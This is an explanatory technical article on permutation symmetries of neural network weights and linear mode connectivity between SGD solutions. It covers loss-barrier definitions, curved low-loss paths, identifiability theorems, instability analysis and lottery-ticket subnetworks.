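# Permutation symmetry of neural network weights and linear connectivity between SGD solutions

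## Weights, training randomness and the loss barrier

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph. Each setting of the weights is a list of numbers, and so a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training the same design twice gives two points that usually lie far apart, even though the networks perform about equally well.

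Research on how such points relate to each other centres on permutation symmetry and linear mode connectivity (LMC). Permutation symmetry means that reordering the neurons in a layer, with matching changes to the neighbouring weights, gives a different point but exactly the same function. Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between them in weight space. A "mode" is a trained, low-loss solution. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that most solutions found by ordinary training have no barrier between them after suitable reordering of their neurons.

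### Where the randomness comes from

The simplest kind of network, the multilayer perceptron, passes its input x through a series of layers. In the notation of Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, z₁ = x and each layer computes

zₗ₊₁ = σ(Wₗzₗ + bₗ)

where Wₗ is a matrix of weights, bₗ is a vector of offsets called biases, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. (A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.) Each entry of zₗ₊₁ is the output of one neuron. Convolutional networks and transformers have more structure, but the bookkeeping is much the same. Stringing all the weights and biases together gives one long vector, θ.

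The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network with weights θ does on a set of examples. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. The error is a cruder measure, the share of examples the network classifies wrongly. Training minimizes the loss because the error changes only in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

The standard training method is mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Starting from random weights, it computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and moves θ a short step in the opposite direction. It then does the same with the next batch, typically for many passes through the data.

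The randomness in training comes from the choice of initial weights and from what happens afterwards, mainly the order of the examples and the random crops and flips (data augmentation) that many image pipelines apply to them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, call the randomness after initialization SGD noise. They treat training as a function that takes the weights at one step and a random draw, and returns the weights at a later step. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also count hardware as a source of randomness, because it does not always produce identical arithmetic from one run to the next.

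Because the two sources are separate, an experimenter can hold one fixed and vary the other. Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, for instance, used one random seed for the initial weights, another for the data order and a third for the augmentation. Most experiments on linear connectivity make one of two comparisons:

- **Forked copies** share their weights up to some training step, the fork point, and then train separately on different SGD noise. A fork at step 0 means that the copies share only their initial weights.
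- **Independent runs** start from different random weights and usually see different SGD noise as well.

Copies forked at step 0 differ only in SGD noise, so any barrier between them must come from that noise. A barrier between independent runs could come from SGD noise or from the different initial weights. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used a design between these two. They started every run from the same pretrained language model, but a single seed set both the data order and the initial weights of a new output layer. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, mostly held the SGD noise fixed and gave the two copies different training data.

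### The linear path and two ways to measure its barrier

Given two weight vectors θ₁ and θ₂, the linear path between them is

θ(α) = (1−α)θ₁ + αθ₂, for α from 0 to 1.

Every point on this path is a complete network that can be run on data, although training produced only the two endpoints. In the midpoint network, at α = 1/2, each weight is the average of the two original weights. Researchers look for a barrier by measuring the loss of the networks at several values of α. In general, there is no reason to expect these networks to perform well, because a network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights. Averaging two networks' weights is therefore quite different from averaging their outputs.

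The loss barrier is the largest rise along this path relative to the two ends. Frankle and colleagues measure the rise from the mean of the endpoints, which gives what one can call the mean-based barrier:

max over α of L(θ(α)) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)]

(They wrote it for error; later work uses the same formula for loss.) Entezari and colleagues subtract a baseline that moves with α, the value the loss would have if it changed at a constant rate from one end to the other. This is the interpolated barrier:

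max over α of { L(θ(α)) − [(1−α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)] }

The two formulas give the same barrier when the endpoints have equal loss, but they can differ when the losses are unequal. Suppose the loss rises in a straight line from 0.10 at one network to 0.30 at the other. The mean-based barrier is 0.10, which is the maximum loss of 0.30 minus the endpoint mean of 0.20. The interpolated barrier is 0, because the loss never rises above the straight line between the endpoint losses. Entezari and colleagues changed the formula so that a steady change from a better network to a worse one would not count as an obstacle.

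The mean-based barrier is always at least half the gap between the endpoint losses, since the maximum is at least as large as the worse endpoint. It can still be smaller than the interpolated barrier. Suppose the endpoints are the same, with losses of 0.10 and 0.30, but the loss rises to 0.28 a quarter of the way along and then slowly to 0.30. The mean-based barrier is still 0.10, while the interpolated barrier is at least 0.13, because the baseline at the quarter point is only 0.15. Ainsworth and colleagues avoid the problem by stating the mean-based definition only for endpoints of about equal loss.

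Both formulas remain in use. *The Butterfly Effect* and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), a study of network width, use the interpolated barrier, while *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean-based one. The choice of formula hardly matters for two networks of similar quality, but it matters more when one is clearly better than the other.

### What counts as near zero

Two networks have LMC when the barrier between them is close to zero, and the threshold for "close" is a convention. Frankle and colleagues accept a rise in error of less than 2 percentage points, partly to allow for noise and partly because earlier studies of curved paths had found increases of that size. Altıntaş and colleagues also give 2 percentage points (0.02) as an example of a low barrier. They propose dividing the barrier by the average test accuracy of the two networks to make barriers comparable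 between easy and hard datasets. A 2-point rise in error is a larger share of a network's accuracy if the network is right only 30% of the time.

Studies also differ in what they measure and in how finely they sample the line. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which examines small transformers on a number-theory task, uses a third definition of the barrier, 1 minus the lowest accuracy on the line. Every endpoint in that study has an accuracy of about 0.99, so the result differs by only about 0.01 from a barrier measured relative to the endpoints, but the difference would be large for weaker networks.

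| Study | Quantity | Baseline | Points on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and colleagues | training or test error | mean of endpoints | 30 |
| Entezari and colleagues | mainly training loss | interpolated endpoints | midpoint only |
| Altıntaş and colleagues | training or test error | mean of endpoints | 11 |
| *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* | accuracy | perfect accuracy | 21 |

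Entezari and colleagues could use the midpoint alone because, in their experiments, its value differed from the true maximum by less than 10⁻⁴. This works when the loss has a single hump centred at the midpoint, but it would miss a hump elsewhere.

Whether to measure the barrier on training or test data depends on the question. Kwok and colleagues use training loss because they are studying the shape of the surface on which training takes place. Someone who plans to deploy an averaged network would care about test error. The two measurements often agree, but Frankle and colleagues found somewhat higher barriers on training data than on test data for their two largest networks.

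Loss and error can disagree more seriously. In some experiments by Hepburn and colleagues, the loss barrier was small, between 0.1 and 1, while accuracy fell by as much as 15%. They also warn that a flat line in test loss can result from overfitting. This may be because an overfitted network's confident mistakes already give it a high test loss, which leaves less room for the loss to rise between the two solutions. Error, in contrast, has a ceiling. With ten equally common classes, a network that guesses is wrong 90% of the time, so an error barrier cannot distinguish a midpoint network that performs no better than guessing from one with an even higher loss.

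Barrier formulas also don't measure how good the best point on the path is. Kiss and colleagues trained pairs of very wide ResNet-20s (a small image classifier), reordered the neurons of one network in each pair to match the other, and tested points on the line between them. A tenth of the way from either end, test accuracy was on average 0.18 percentage points higher than at the nearer endpoint, a small gain.

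### Curved paths

Before most of this work on straight lines, two groups showed in 2018 that paths of low loss can connect independently trained networks. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, took ten solutions for each of several image classifiers and searched for such paths between them. Their method starts with a chain of points on the straight line between two solutions. It then moves each point downhill in loss, at right angles to the chain, and adds points wherever the loss between neighbours is still high. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the average training loss was 0.016 at the solutions and 0.032 at the highest point of the paths, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. Test error was 8.9% at the worst point and 8.5% at the ends.

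Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that a path with a single bend can connect two SGD solutions while loss and error stay nearly constant. They find the path by repeatedly picking a random point on it, computing the loss there, and moving the bend to lower that loss. On straight lines between the same kinds of solutions, test error on CIFAR-10 peaked at 66% for a wide residual network, 80% for a deep one, and 90% for VGG-16, an older design without skip connections. Random guessing would also give 90% error.

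Almost all the evidence for curved paths came from image classifiers until Yao, Zhang and Tian (*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, 2026) built them for an image generator and for a model that matches images to captions. Their method moves a few layers at a time toward the second network and retrains briefly after each move. In several layers, the path ended near the second network's weights but did not reach them.

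Many researchers insist on a straight line because a curved path is found by a search, which has millions of dimensions in which to get around any obstacle. Draxler and colleagues give a toy example in which two hidden neurons together solve a simple logic problem. Swapping the neurons' roles leaves the function unchanged, but on any continuous path between the two arrangements, the network misclassifies something along the way. Adding a spare neuron solves the problem because it can stand in for one of the others while they change places, and large networks have plenty of spare neurons.

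If nearly every pair of solutions is connected by a curved path, finding one gives little information about a particular pair. For this reason, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, consider only straight lines. The two networks fully determine the line between them. Straight lines also matter in practice because averaging two networks' weights, which combines them with little computation, gives the midpoint of the line. If that midpoint has high loss, a low-loss curve around it doesn't help.

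### Basins and convexity

Researchers often describe two networks with LMC as lying in the same basin. Neyshabur and colleagues note that people use "basin" loosely for any area of low loss, and propose a stricter definition, which is roughly a convex set of weights (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) where the loss stays close to its average and outside which the loss rises.

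Logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, has a convex loss, so along the straight line between any two solutions the loss never rises above the linear interpolation of the endpoint losses. Any two solutions should therefore have linear mode connectivity (LMC), whatever their initial weights, and Altıntaş and colleagues measured error barriers of at most 0.12 percentage points. Networks with hidden layers have no such guarantee, so a barrier between two of their solutions is evidence about the shape of the loss surface.

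A clear barrier in the interpolated loss shows that the loss is not convex between the two networks, but a flat line is not enough to establish that it is convex in the region around them. Kwok and colleagues state that they need extra assumptions to infer a shared basin from a zero barrier.

In a made-up example, three networks A, B and C have a loss of 27abc at the weighted average aA + bB + cC, where a + b + c = 1. On the line between any two of them, the third coefficient is zero, so the loss is zero and there is no barrier. At the centre of the triangle, where each coefficient is 1/3, the loss is 1. Juneja and colleagues found a milder version of this in fine-tuned language models. When they plotted the loss over the plane through three models at a time, it was higher in the middle, even among models that were well connected in pairs.

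A zero barrier does not imply that the loss is convex along the line. Suppose the loss starts at 0.30, falls to 0.10, rises to 0.25 at the midpoint, falls back to 0.10 and ends at 0.30. Both formulas give a barrier of zero because the hump in the middle is lower than the ends. Juneja and colleagues therefore define a convexity gap, the largest barrier between any two points on the line, which is 0.15 here. Hepburn and colleagues found such humps in practice, sometimes with a drop in accuracy, and measured them from the neighbouring low points instead of from the ends.

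Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, measured curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises when one steps away from a point. Along curved low-loss paths, curvature rose sharply between the endpoints. When they started networks partway along such a path and kept them on it, SGD noise pushed them back toward an endpoint, and did so faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates. Curvature also rose along straight lines between forked copies. As they moved the fork point later, the bump in the loss faded before the bump in the curvature did.

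## Why reordering neurons leaves the function unchanged

Each neuron in the layer after a hidden layer receives a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' outputs, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

### The algebra

In the multilayer perceptron, where zₗ₊₁ = σ(Wₗzₗ + bₗ), row i of Wₗ holds the weights coming into neuron i, and column i of the next matrix, Wₗ₊₁, holds the weights going out of it. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by P on the left reorders rows, and multiplying by its transpose Pᵀ on the right reorders columns in the same way. Ainsworth and colleagues write the reordered network as

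W′ₗ = PWₗ, b′ₗ = Pbₗ, W′ₗ₊₁ = Wₗ₊₁Pᵀ

with all other weights unchanged. The output of the reordered layer is

σ(PWₗzₗ + Pbₗ) = σ(P(Wₗzₗ + bₗ)) = Pσ(Wₗzₗ + bₗ) = Pzₗ₊₁

which has the same entries as before in a new order. The next layer multiplies this by Wₗ₊₁Pᵀ. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix, the product is Wₗ₊₁PᵀPzₗ₊₁ = Wₗ₊₁zₗ₊₁, the same as in the original network.

P can move outside σ because σ acts on each number separately, so reordering before or after applying σ gives the same result. This holds for any such σ, which is why permutation is the most basic equivalence in the catalogue of *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023). A matrix that mixed neurons together generally could not be moved outside σ. With ReLU, for example, adding 1 and −1 and then applying σ gives 0, while applying σ to each and then adding gives 1.

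Each hidden layer can have its own permutation. The input and output layers must keep their order, because each input is a particular pixel and each output a particular class. In a convolutional network the interchangeable units are channels, and in a transformer they include attention heads.

Some architectures restrict which permutations leave the function unchanged. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, zₗ₊₁ = zₗ + F(zₗ). If P reorders zₗ, it must also reorder the output of F, since otherwise the addition would pair up the wrong neurons. All the layers that write to one residual stream must therefore share a permutation, and the layers that read from the stream must reorder their incoming weights to match. Hidden layers inside F can still be permuted independently.

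Ainsworth and colleagues describe two more restrictions on reordering. Group normalization groups channels by position, so an arbitrary reordering can change the result. The ConvNeXt image classifier has surprisingly few permutation symmetries because it relies heavily on depth-wise convolutions, which process each channel separately and so tie the output order to the input order. In a network with some connections permanently missing, a neuron may lack the connections needed to take over another's role.

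### A network with two neurons

Take a network with one input, one output, two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The network's output equals x for every input x. Listing the two incoming weights and then the two outgoing weights gives θ = (1, −1, 1, −1). Swapping the neurons gives θ′ = (−1, 1, −1, 1), which is −θ. The two points are on opposite sides of the origin, 4 apart.

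Along the linear path between them, every weight is multiplied by c = 1 − 2α, and the network computes c²x. Suppose the target is y = x, the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is the mean squared error. The loss at α is then

(1 − c²)² = 16α²(1−α)²

The loss along the straight line between the two networks' weights is 0 at both ends, about 0.56 a quarter of the way along, and 1 at the midpoint, where every weight is zero and so is the output. The barrier is 1, as large as the loss of a network that ignores its input, even though the endpoints compute the same function. It comes from the order of the neurons, not from what the networks learned, so swapping the neurons of either network removes it.

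### How many copies there are, and how far apart

A layer with n neurons has n! orderings. Each layer can be reordered independently, so a network with hidden layers of n₁, n₂, … neurons has n₁! × n₂! × … copies. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) point out in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* that the copies are all different only if no two neurons in a layer have identical incoming weights and biases. This condition almost certainly holds after random initialisation.

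A single layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the network's function. Ainsworth and colleagues list 10^3498 such orderings for a perceptron with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, though the product (512!)³ is about 4 × 10^3499. They list 10^35160 for VGG16 and 10^55109 for ResNet50, compared with an estimated 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

All the copies lie at the same distance from the origin, because reordering only moves the entries of θ around. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, proved that the copies of an optimum all lie on one sphere. How far apart they are on that sphere follows from a short calculation. If θ′ is a reordered copy of θ, then

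‖θ − θ′‖² = 2‖θ‖² − 2θ·θ′

For a single hidden layer of n neurons, let vᵢ be the vector of all weights into and out of neuron i, and let v̄ be the average of these vectors. A random reordering θ′ pairs each neuron with a randomly chosen one, so the average of θ·θ′ over all orderings is n‖v̄‖². If v̄ = 0, the root-mean-square distance between θ and θ′ is therefore √2·‖θ‖. In the two-neuron example, v̄ = 0 and ‖θ‖² = 4. Its two orderings, counting the unchanged one, have squared distances of 0 and 16 from θ, which average to 8, or 2‖θ‖².

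Almost all reordered copies of a large network lie at about the same distance from the original. If the N weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, the dot product θ·θ′ of the original and reordered weights is usually about 1/√N as large as ‖θ‖², or one part in a thousand for a million weights. The same reasoning holds with several hidden layers. The weight vectors of a network and its randomly reordered copy are thus nearly at right angles, and their midpoint is about 0.71 times as far from the origin as they are. Trained weights meet the zero-mean condition only roughly, and any component that all the neurons share brings the copies closer together.

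### Rescaling and sign flips

Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can also leave the function unchanged. Since λ·ReLU(u) = ReLU(λu) for any positive λ, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ gives the same output. In the two-neuron network, (10, −1, 0.1, −1) computes the same function as (1, −1, 1, −1).

Unlike permutation, rescaling is a continuous symmetry. Gradually increasing λ traces a curve of networks that compute the same function, whereas swapping two neurons is a jump. Rescaled copies can also have weights of very different sizes, and Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* that the barrier on the straight line between two such copies can be arbitrarily high.

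Entezari and colleagues nevertheless leave rescaling out of their conjecture. They argue that SGD tends toward solutions with balanced weights, so it is much more likely to reach one particular scaling than the others, but equally likely to reach any ordering.

Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalizes large weights, treats rescaling and reordering differently. If a neuron's incoming weights have length p and its outgoing weights have length q, multiplying the incoming weights by λ and dividing the outgoing weights by λ changes the neuron's penalty to λ²p² + q²/λ². The penalty is smallest at a single scaling, λ² = q/p, which makes the two lengths equal, but it is the same for every ordering of the neurons.

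Tanh networks have a sign-flip symmetry but no rescaling symmetry. Since tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron, including its bias, leaves its contribution unchanged. Together with reordering, this gives a layer of n tanh neurons 2ⁿ·n! equivalent settings, or about 3.7 billion for ten neurons. Averaging a tanh neuron with its flipped version sets all its weights to zero, which deletes the neuron.

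### When equal functions imply equal weights

To judge whether all good solutions are copies of one another, we need to know whether these symmetries are the only ones. According to Farrugia-Roberts, in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Hecht-Nielsen began the search for such symmetries in 1990, and Sussmann settled the case of one hidden tanh layer in 1992. Sussmann proved that two irreducible networks of this kind compute the same function if and only if swaps and sign flips turn one into the other.

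An irreducible network is one that cannot do the same job with fewer neurons. For tanh networks with one input and one output, a network is reducible exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- A neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, so it contributes nothing.
- A neuron has an incoming weight of zero, so its output is a constant that the output bias could supply.
- Two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, or the same up to a sign flip, so a single neuron could replace both.

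Exact redundancy of this kind has probability zero under random initialisation. Farrugia-Roberts warns that it may still matter in practice, because training doesn't set weights at random and may favour simpler solutions.

Chen and colleagues extended the result to deeper tanh networks in a different form. They showed that every analytic transformation of weight space that preserves the function of all networks is a combination of swaps and sign flips. (Analytic transformations are smooth, and the condition excludes rules that act only on special weight settings.) A search for the best weights could therefore be limited to a wedge or cone that fills a minute fraction of weight space. For deep tanh networks, *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* proves that two networks with the same output are the same up to these symmetries, provided that their weights and biases avoid certain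 coincidences. For instance, no bias may be zero, and no two biases in a layer may have the same absolute value.

One of these conditions, that no two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias, is necessary for any activation function. If two neurons did, moving outgoing weight from one to the other would leave the function unchanged. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) includes a proof that this condition is the least one must assume.

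ReLU is more awkward, as the two-neuron example shows once we give it biases. For any number t,

ReLU(x + t) − ReLU(−x − t) − t = x

so the point where the two neurons switch on and off can slide anywhere without changing the function. Neither reordering nor rescaling produces this change. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, traced it to pairs of neurons of which one is active exactly where the other is not. Together such a pair can behave like a neuron with no activation function at all. They proved that, apart from degenerate situations like this one, permutation and positive rescaling are the only symmetries of a ReLU network with a single hidden layer.

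In deeper ReLU networks, exceptions need not be degenerate. Petzka and colleagues consider two neurons in a later layer whose incoming weights are all positive. Their inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so the neurons are always active and ReLU leaves their values unchanged. One can then mix the two neurons with an invertible positive matrix and undo the mixing in the next layer. Small changes to the weights don't remove this symmetry. But it may be rare in practice, since in a small network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, about half of each neuron's incoming weights were negative.

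Later work on deep ReLU networks has mostly looked for conditions under which permutation and positive rescaling are the only symmetries. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives sufficient conditions for the function to determine the weights up to these two symmetries. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) proved that every architecture where no layer is narrower than the input has weight settings with no other symmetries. Other weight settings do have additional symmetries, called hidden symmetries.

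*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) shows, in a newer proof, why sign flips generally change a ReLU network's function. Since ReLU(−u) = ReLU(u) − u, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights changes the network's output by a linear term. Under the paper's conditions on the weights, these terms cannot cancel, so the function changes.

All these theorems concern networks that compute exactly the same function, which limits their use for comparing trained networks. Two independent runs usually reach similar accuracy but not the same function, so the theorems don't show that the networks are approximate copies of each other. The theorems also mostly compare functions over all possible inputs, while training constrains a network only on the data. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, examine layers whose inputs fill only a low-dimensional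 part of the input space, which is common in practice. For example, a neuron that receives no input from one pixel of an image may recover that pixel's brightness from correlated pixels nearby. Very different weights can then give nearly the same behaviour on the data, even in architectures designed to have no permutation symmetry.

### The landscape between copies

Loss usually rises along a straight line between two copies of a network that differ only in neuron order, but other paths keep it lower. Brea and colleagues built paths that swap two neurons in the same layer. They move the neurons' incoming weight vectors together in small steps, retraining all the other weights at each step. Once the vectors coincide, the two neurons have identical outputs, so outgoing weight can shift from one to the other without changing the network's function until their outgoing weights are equal. At this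 "permutation point" the neurons are interchangeable, so swapping their labels and retracing the path leads to the reordered copy.

The permutation point corresponds to the best solution of a network with one fewer neuron, or at least to a point where that smaller network's gradient is zero. The full network's gradient is zero there too. The point lies on a plateau with at least as many flat directions as there are neurons in the next layer, because each of those neurons can split its total incoming weight from the merged pair between the two in any proportion.

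Brea and colleagues proved that, from one such plateau, the layer can reach every other ordering without any further rise in loss, because merging two neurons leaves one effectively spare. In a layer of n neurons, the number of permutation points for each merged solution is (n−1)/2 times the number of copies of a minimum.

If the path starts at a minimum, it must cross a saddle, a point where the loss curves downward in one direction and not in the others. The saddle may be the permutation point itself or an earlier point on the path. Brea and colleagues tested the construction on small MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 10, 15, 20 or 25 neurons, using six trained networks for each width. They used each network's own outputs as the training target, so the starting loss was zero. In most cases the loss rose steadily up to the permutation point, so this point was the saddle. The rise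 was smaller in wider networks, and training accuracy fell only marginally. The conditions were favourable because the two merged neurons already had similar weights.

Adding a spare neuron can remove the rise in loss, as in the toy example by Draxler and colleagues. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved a general version in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. They assume that the smallest network able to reach zero loss has only one solution, apart from reordering. That network's zero-loss points are isolated, but adding one neuron to each hidden layer joins them into a single connected set. For example, a network with three neurons in one hidden layer has six isolated solutions, and adding a fourth neuron turns them into 60 flat pieces that connect to each other.

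The two-neuron network is an example of this. Each pair of numbers in the table gives a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and neuron C is the spare.

| Step | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Change C's incoming weight | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Shift outgoing weight from A to C | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Change A's incoming weight | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
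| Shift outgoing weight from B to A | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Change B's incoming weight | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Shift outgoing weight from C to B | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Reset C | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The network computes f(x) = x throughout this path because a neuron's incoming weight changes only while its outgoing weight is zero, and outgoing weight moves only between neurons with the same incoming weight. On the straight line from the first row to the last, the loss still rises to 1 because the spare neuron stays at zero throughout.

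Farrugia-Roberts proved that a path of at most seven straight segments can join any two equivalent networks with one hidden tanh layer if half the neurons are redundant.

Extra width also affects how easily training finds these solutions. Merged neurons create saddles as well as connections, and Şimşek and colleagues counted both. With only a few spare neurons, the flat sets of saddles far outnumber the flat pieces of the zero-loss set, but with many spare neurons the reverse is true. The researchers also trained networks from 50 random starting points to reproduce the output of a network with four hidden neurons. Networks with five neurons reached zero loss only some of the time, while networks with 45 did so consistently.

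### Why training has no preferred ordering

SGD treats all orderings alike, and the reason is again algebraic. Let π be the operation that reorders a weight vector, so that L(πθ) = L(θ) on any batch of examples. Reordering the weights reorders the gradient in the same way, that is, ∇L(πθ) = π∇L(θ). One step with learning rate η from the reordered weights therefore gives

πθ − η∇L(πθ) = π(θ − η∇L(θ))

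which is the reordered version of the step from θ. By repeating the argument for every batch, we find that a permuted initialisation, trained on the same batches in the same order, ends at the permuted solution. This property is called equivariance. Momentum and weight decay preserve it, since they treat every weight by the same rule. It is exact only in exact arithmetic, because a computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can round them differently.

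The usual initialisations draw the weights within each matrix independently from one distribution, so a set of starting weights and its reordered versions are equally likely. Together with equivariance, this means that SGD reaches every reordered copy of a given solution with equal probability. As Ainsworth and colleagues put it, only the random seed determines which copy a run converges to.

Suppose two independent runs found the same solution except for the order of the neurons. The order in one network would be uniformly random relative to the order in the other. On average, only one neuron per layer would be in the same position in both networks, whether the layer had ten neurons or ten thousand. Interpolating linearly between the networks would therefore mostly average unrelated neurons, and a loss barrier could appear even though both runs had learned the same function.

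Copies forked at step 0 share an initialisation, so their neurons start in the same order. Neuron 17, for example, has the same initial weights in both copies. Bürgin and colleagues go further and say that, in a layer with full permutation symmetry, the initialisation determines which neuron learns which feature.

Equivariance alone does not guarantee that forked copies stay matched, because it assumes identical batches and the copies see different ones. Şimşek and colleagues proved that two neurons that start out different never become identical in finite time under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps and no SGD noise. But two neurons can trade roles without ever being identical, because each has many weights and they can move around each other in weight space. SGD noise could therefore push neuron 17 toward one feature in the first copy and toward another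 in the second.

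## Copies of one network trained on different data orders

In small networks, SGD noise often fails to separate copies forked at step 0, and the straight line between them stays flat.

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives an early example, from a study of why mathematical guarantees on test error are so loose. Nagarajan and Kolter trained two multilayer perceptrons with 1,024 neurons per layer on MNIST, starting from the same initialisation but using separate random draws of the data. They trained on one example at a time until each network classified 99% of its training images correctly by a wide margin. Every network they tested on the straight line between the two had the same test error as the endpoints. They concluded that, for a fixed initialisation, SGD explores the same basin whichever training set it sees.

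The line of flat test error between the two networks was fairly long. Its length grew with the number of training images, as did the distance between networks trained on the same images in different orders. Nagarajan and Kolter reported only test error along the line, for a simple task, and they forked their networks only at initialisation.

### Instability analysis

Frankle and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a procedure that works for any fork point, and called it instability analysis:

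1. Train a network from random initial weights to step k.
2. Make two copies and train each to the end on its own SGD noise.
3. Measure the mean-based error barrier between the finished copies.

They averaged the result over nine combinations of three initialisations and three data orders, and called the network stable at step k if the average was under their 2-point threshold. Every network must be stable at the last step, when the copies have had no time to separate, so the important result is how early stability appears. The design is now routine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as a basic way to analyse a training run and notes that the copies can differ in more than SGD noise.

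Frankle and colleagues tested five standard image classifiers, including ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Only LeNet, a small network for MNIST, was stable from step 0, with error rising by less than one percentage point on the straight path between copies forked at that step. For the other four networks, error on this path rose to the level of random guessing.

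| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | step 0 | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |

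(An epoch is one pass through the training data.) These times are based on test error. Training error gives the same times for the three smaller networks. By training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any fork point that Frankle and colleagues tried.

Later forks leave less time for the copies to drift apart, which could by itself shrink the barrier. To check this, the researchers trained every pair of ResNet-20 or VGG-16 copies for the full number of steps after the fork and restarted the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. They did not report this control for the ImageNet networks, where stability came much later in training.

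The networks were also far from finished learning when they became stable, as the error rates in the table show. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were still closer to their initial weights than to their final ones. The finished copies were far apart. For ResNet-20 forked at step 2,000, the distance between them was more than half the distance one network travels during all of training. The fraction was about a quarter for ResNet-50 and a half for Inception-v3.

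For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, Frankle and colleagues also interpolated between the copies at every epoch. Copies that had LMC at the end of training generally had no barrier between them at any earlier epoch either. When the copies were forked at step 0, a barrier appeared early and grew as they improved.

### Sparse subnetworks

Frankle and colleagues developed this method partly to explain a puzzle about pruning, or deleting weights from a network. You can often delete 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy after some further training, but training such a sparse network from scratch usually gives worse results. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a randomly initialised network nevertheless contains a sparse subnetwork that can reach full accuracy when trained alone.

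The evidence for the lottery ticket hypothesis came from iterative magnitude pruning. This method trains the network to completion, deletes the 20% of weights closest to zero, resets the remaining weights to their initial values, and repeats until the network is sparse enough. It worked for small networks, but in larger ones it produced subnetworks no better than ones chosen at random.

Frankle and colleagues ran instability analysis on the subnetworks. The accuracies below are percentages for subnetworks reset to step 0. "Low" means a learning rate one tenth of the standard rate, and "warmup" means a rate that rises gradually over the first 30,000 steps.

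| Network | Weights kept | Full network | Magnitude pruning | Random pruning | Subnetwork stable at step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 3.5% | 98.3 | 98.2 | 96.7 | yes |
| ResNet-20 | 16.8% | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.6 | no |
| ResNet-20, low | 8.6% | 88.8 | 89.0 | 85.7 | yes |
| ResNet-20, warmup | 8.6% | 89.7 | 89.6 | 85.7 | yes |
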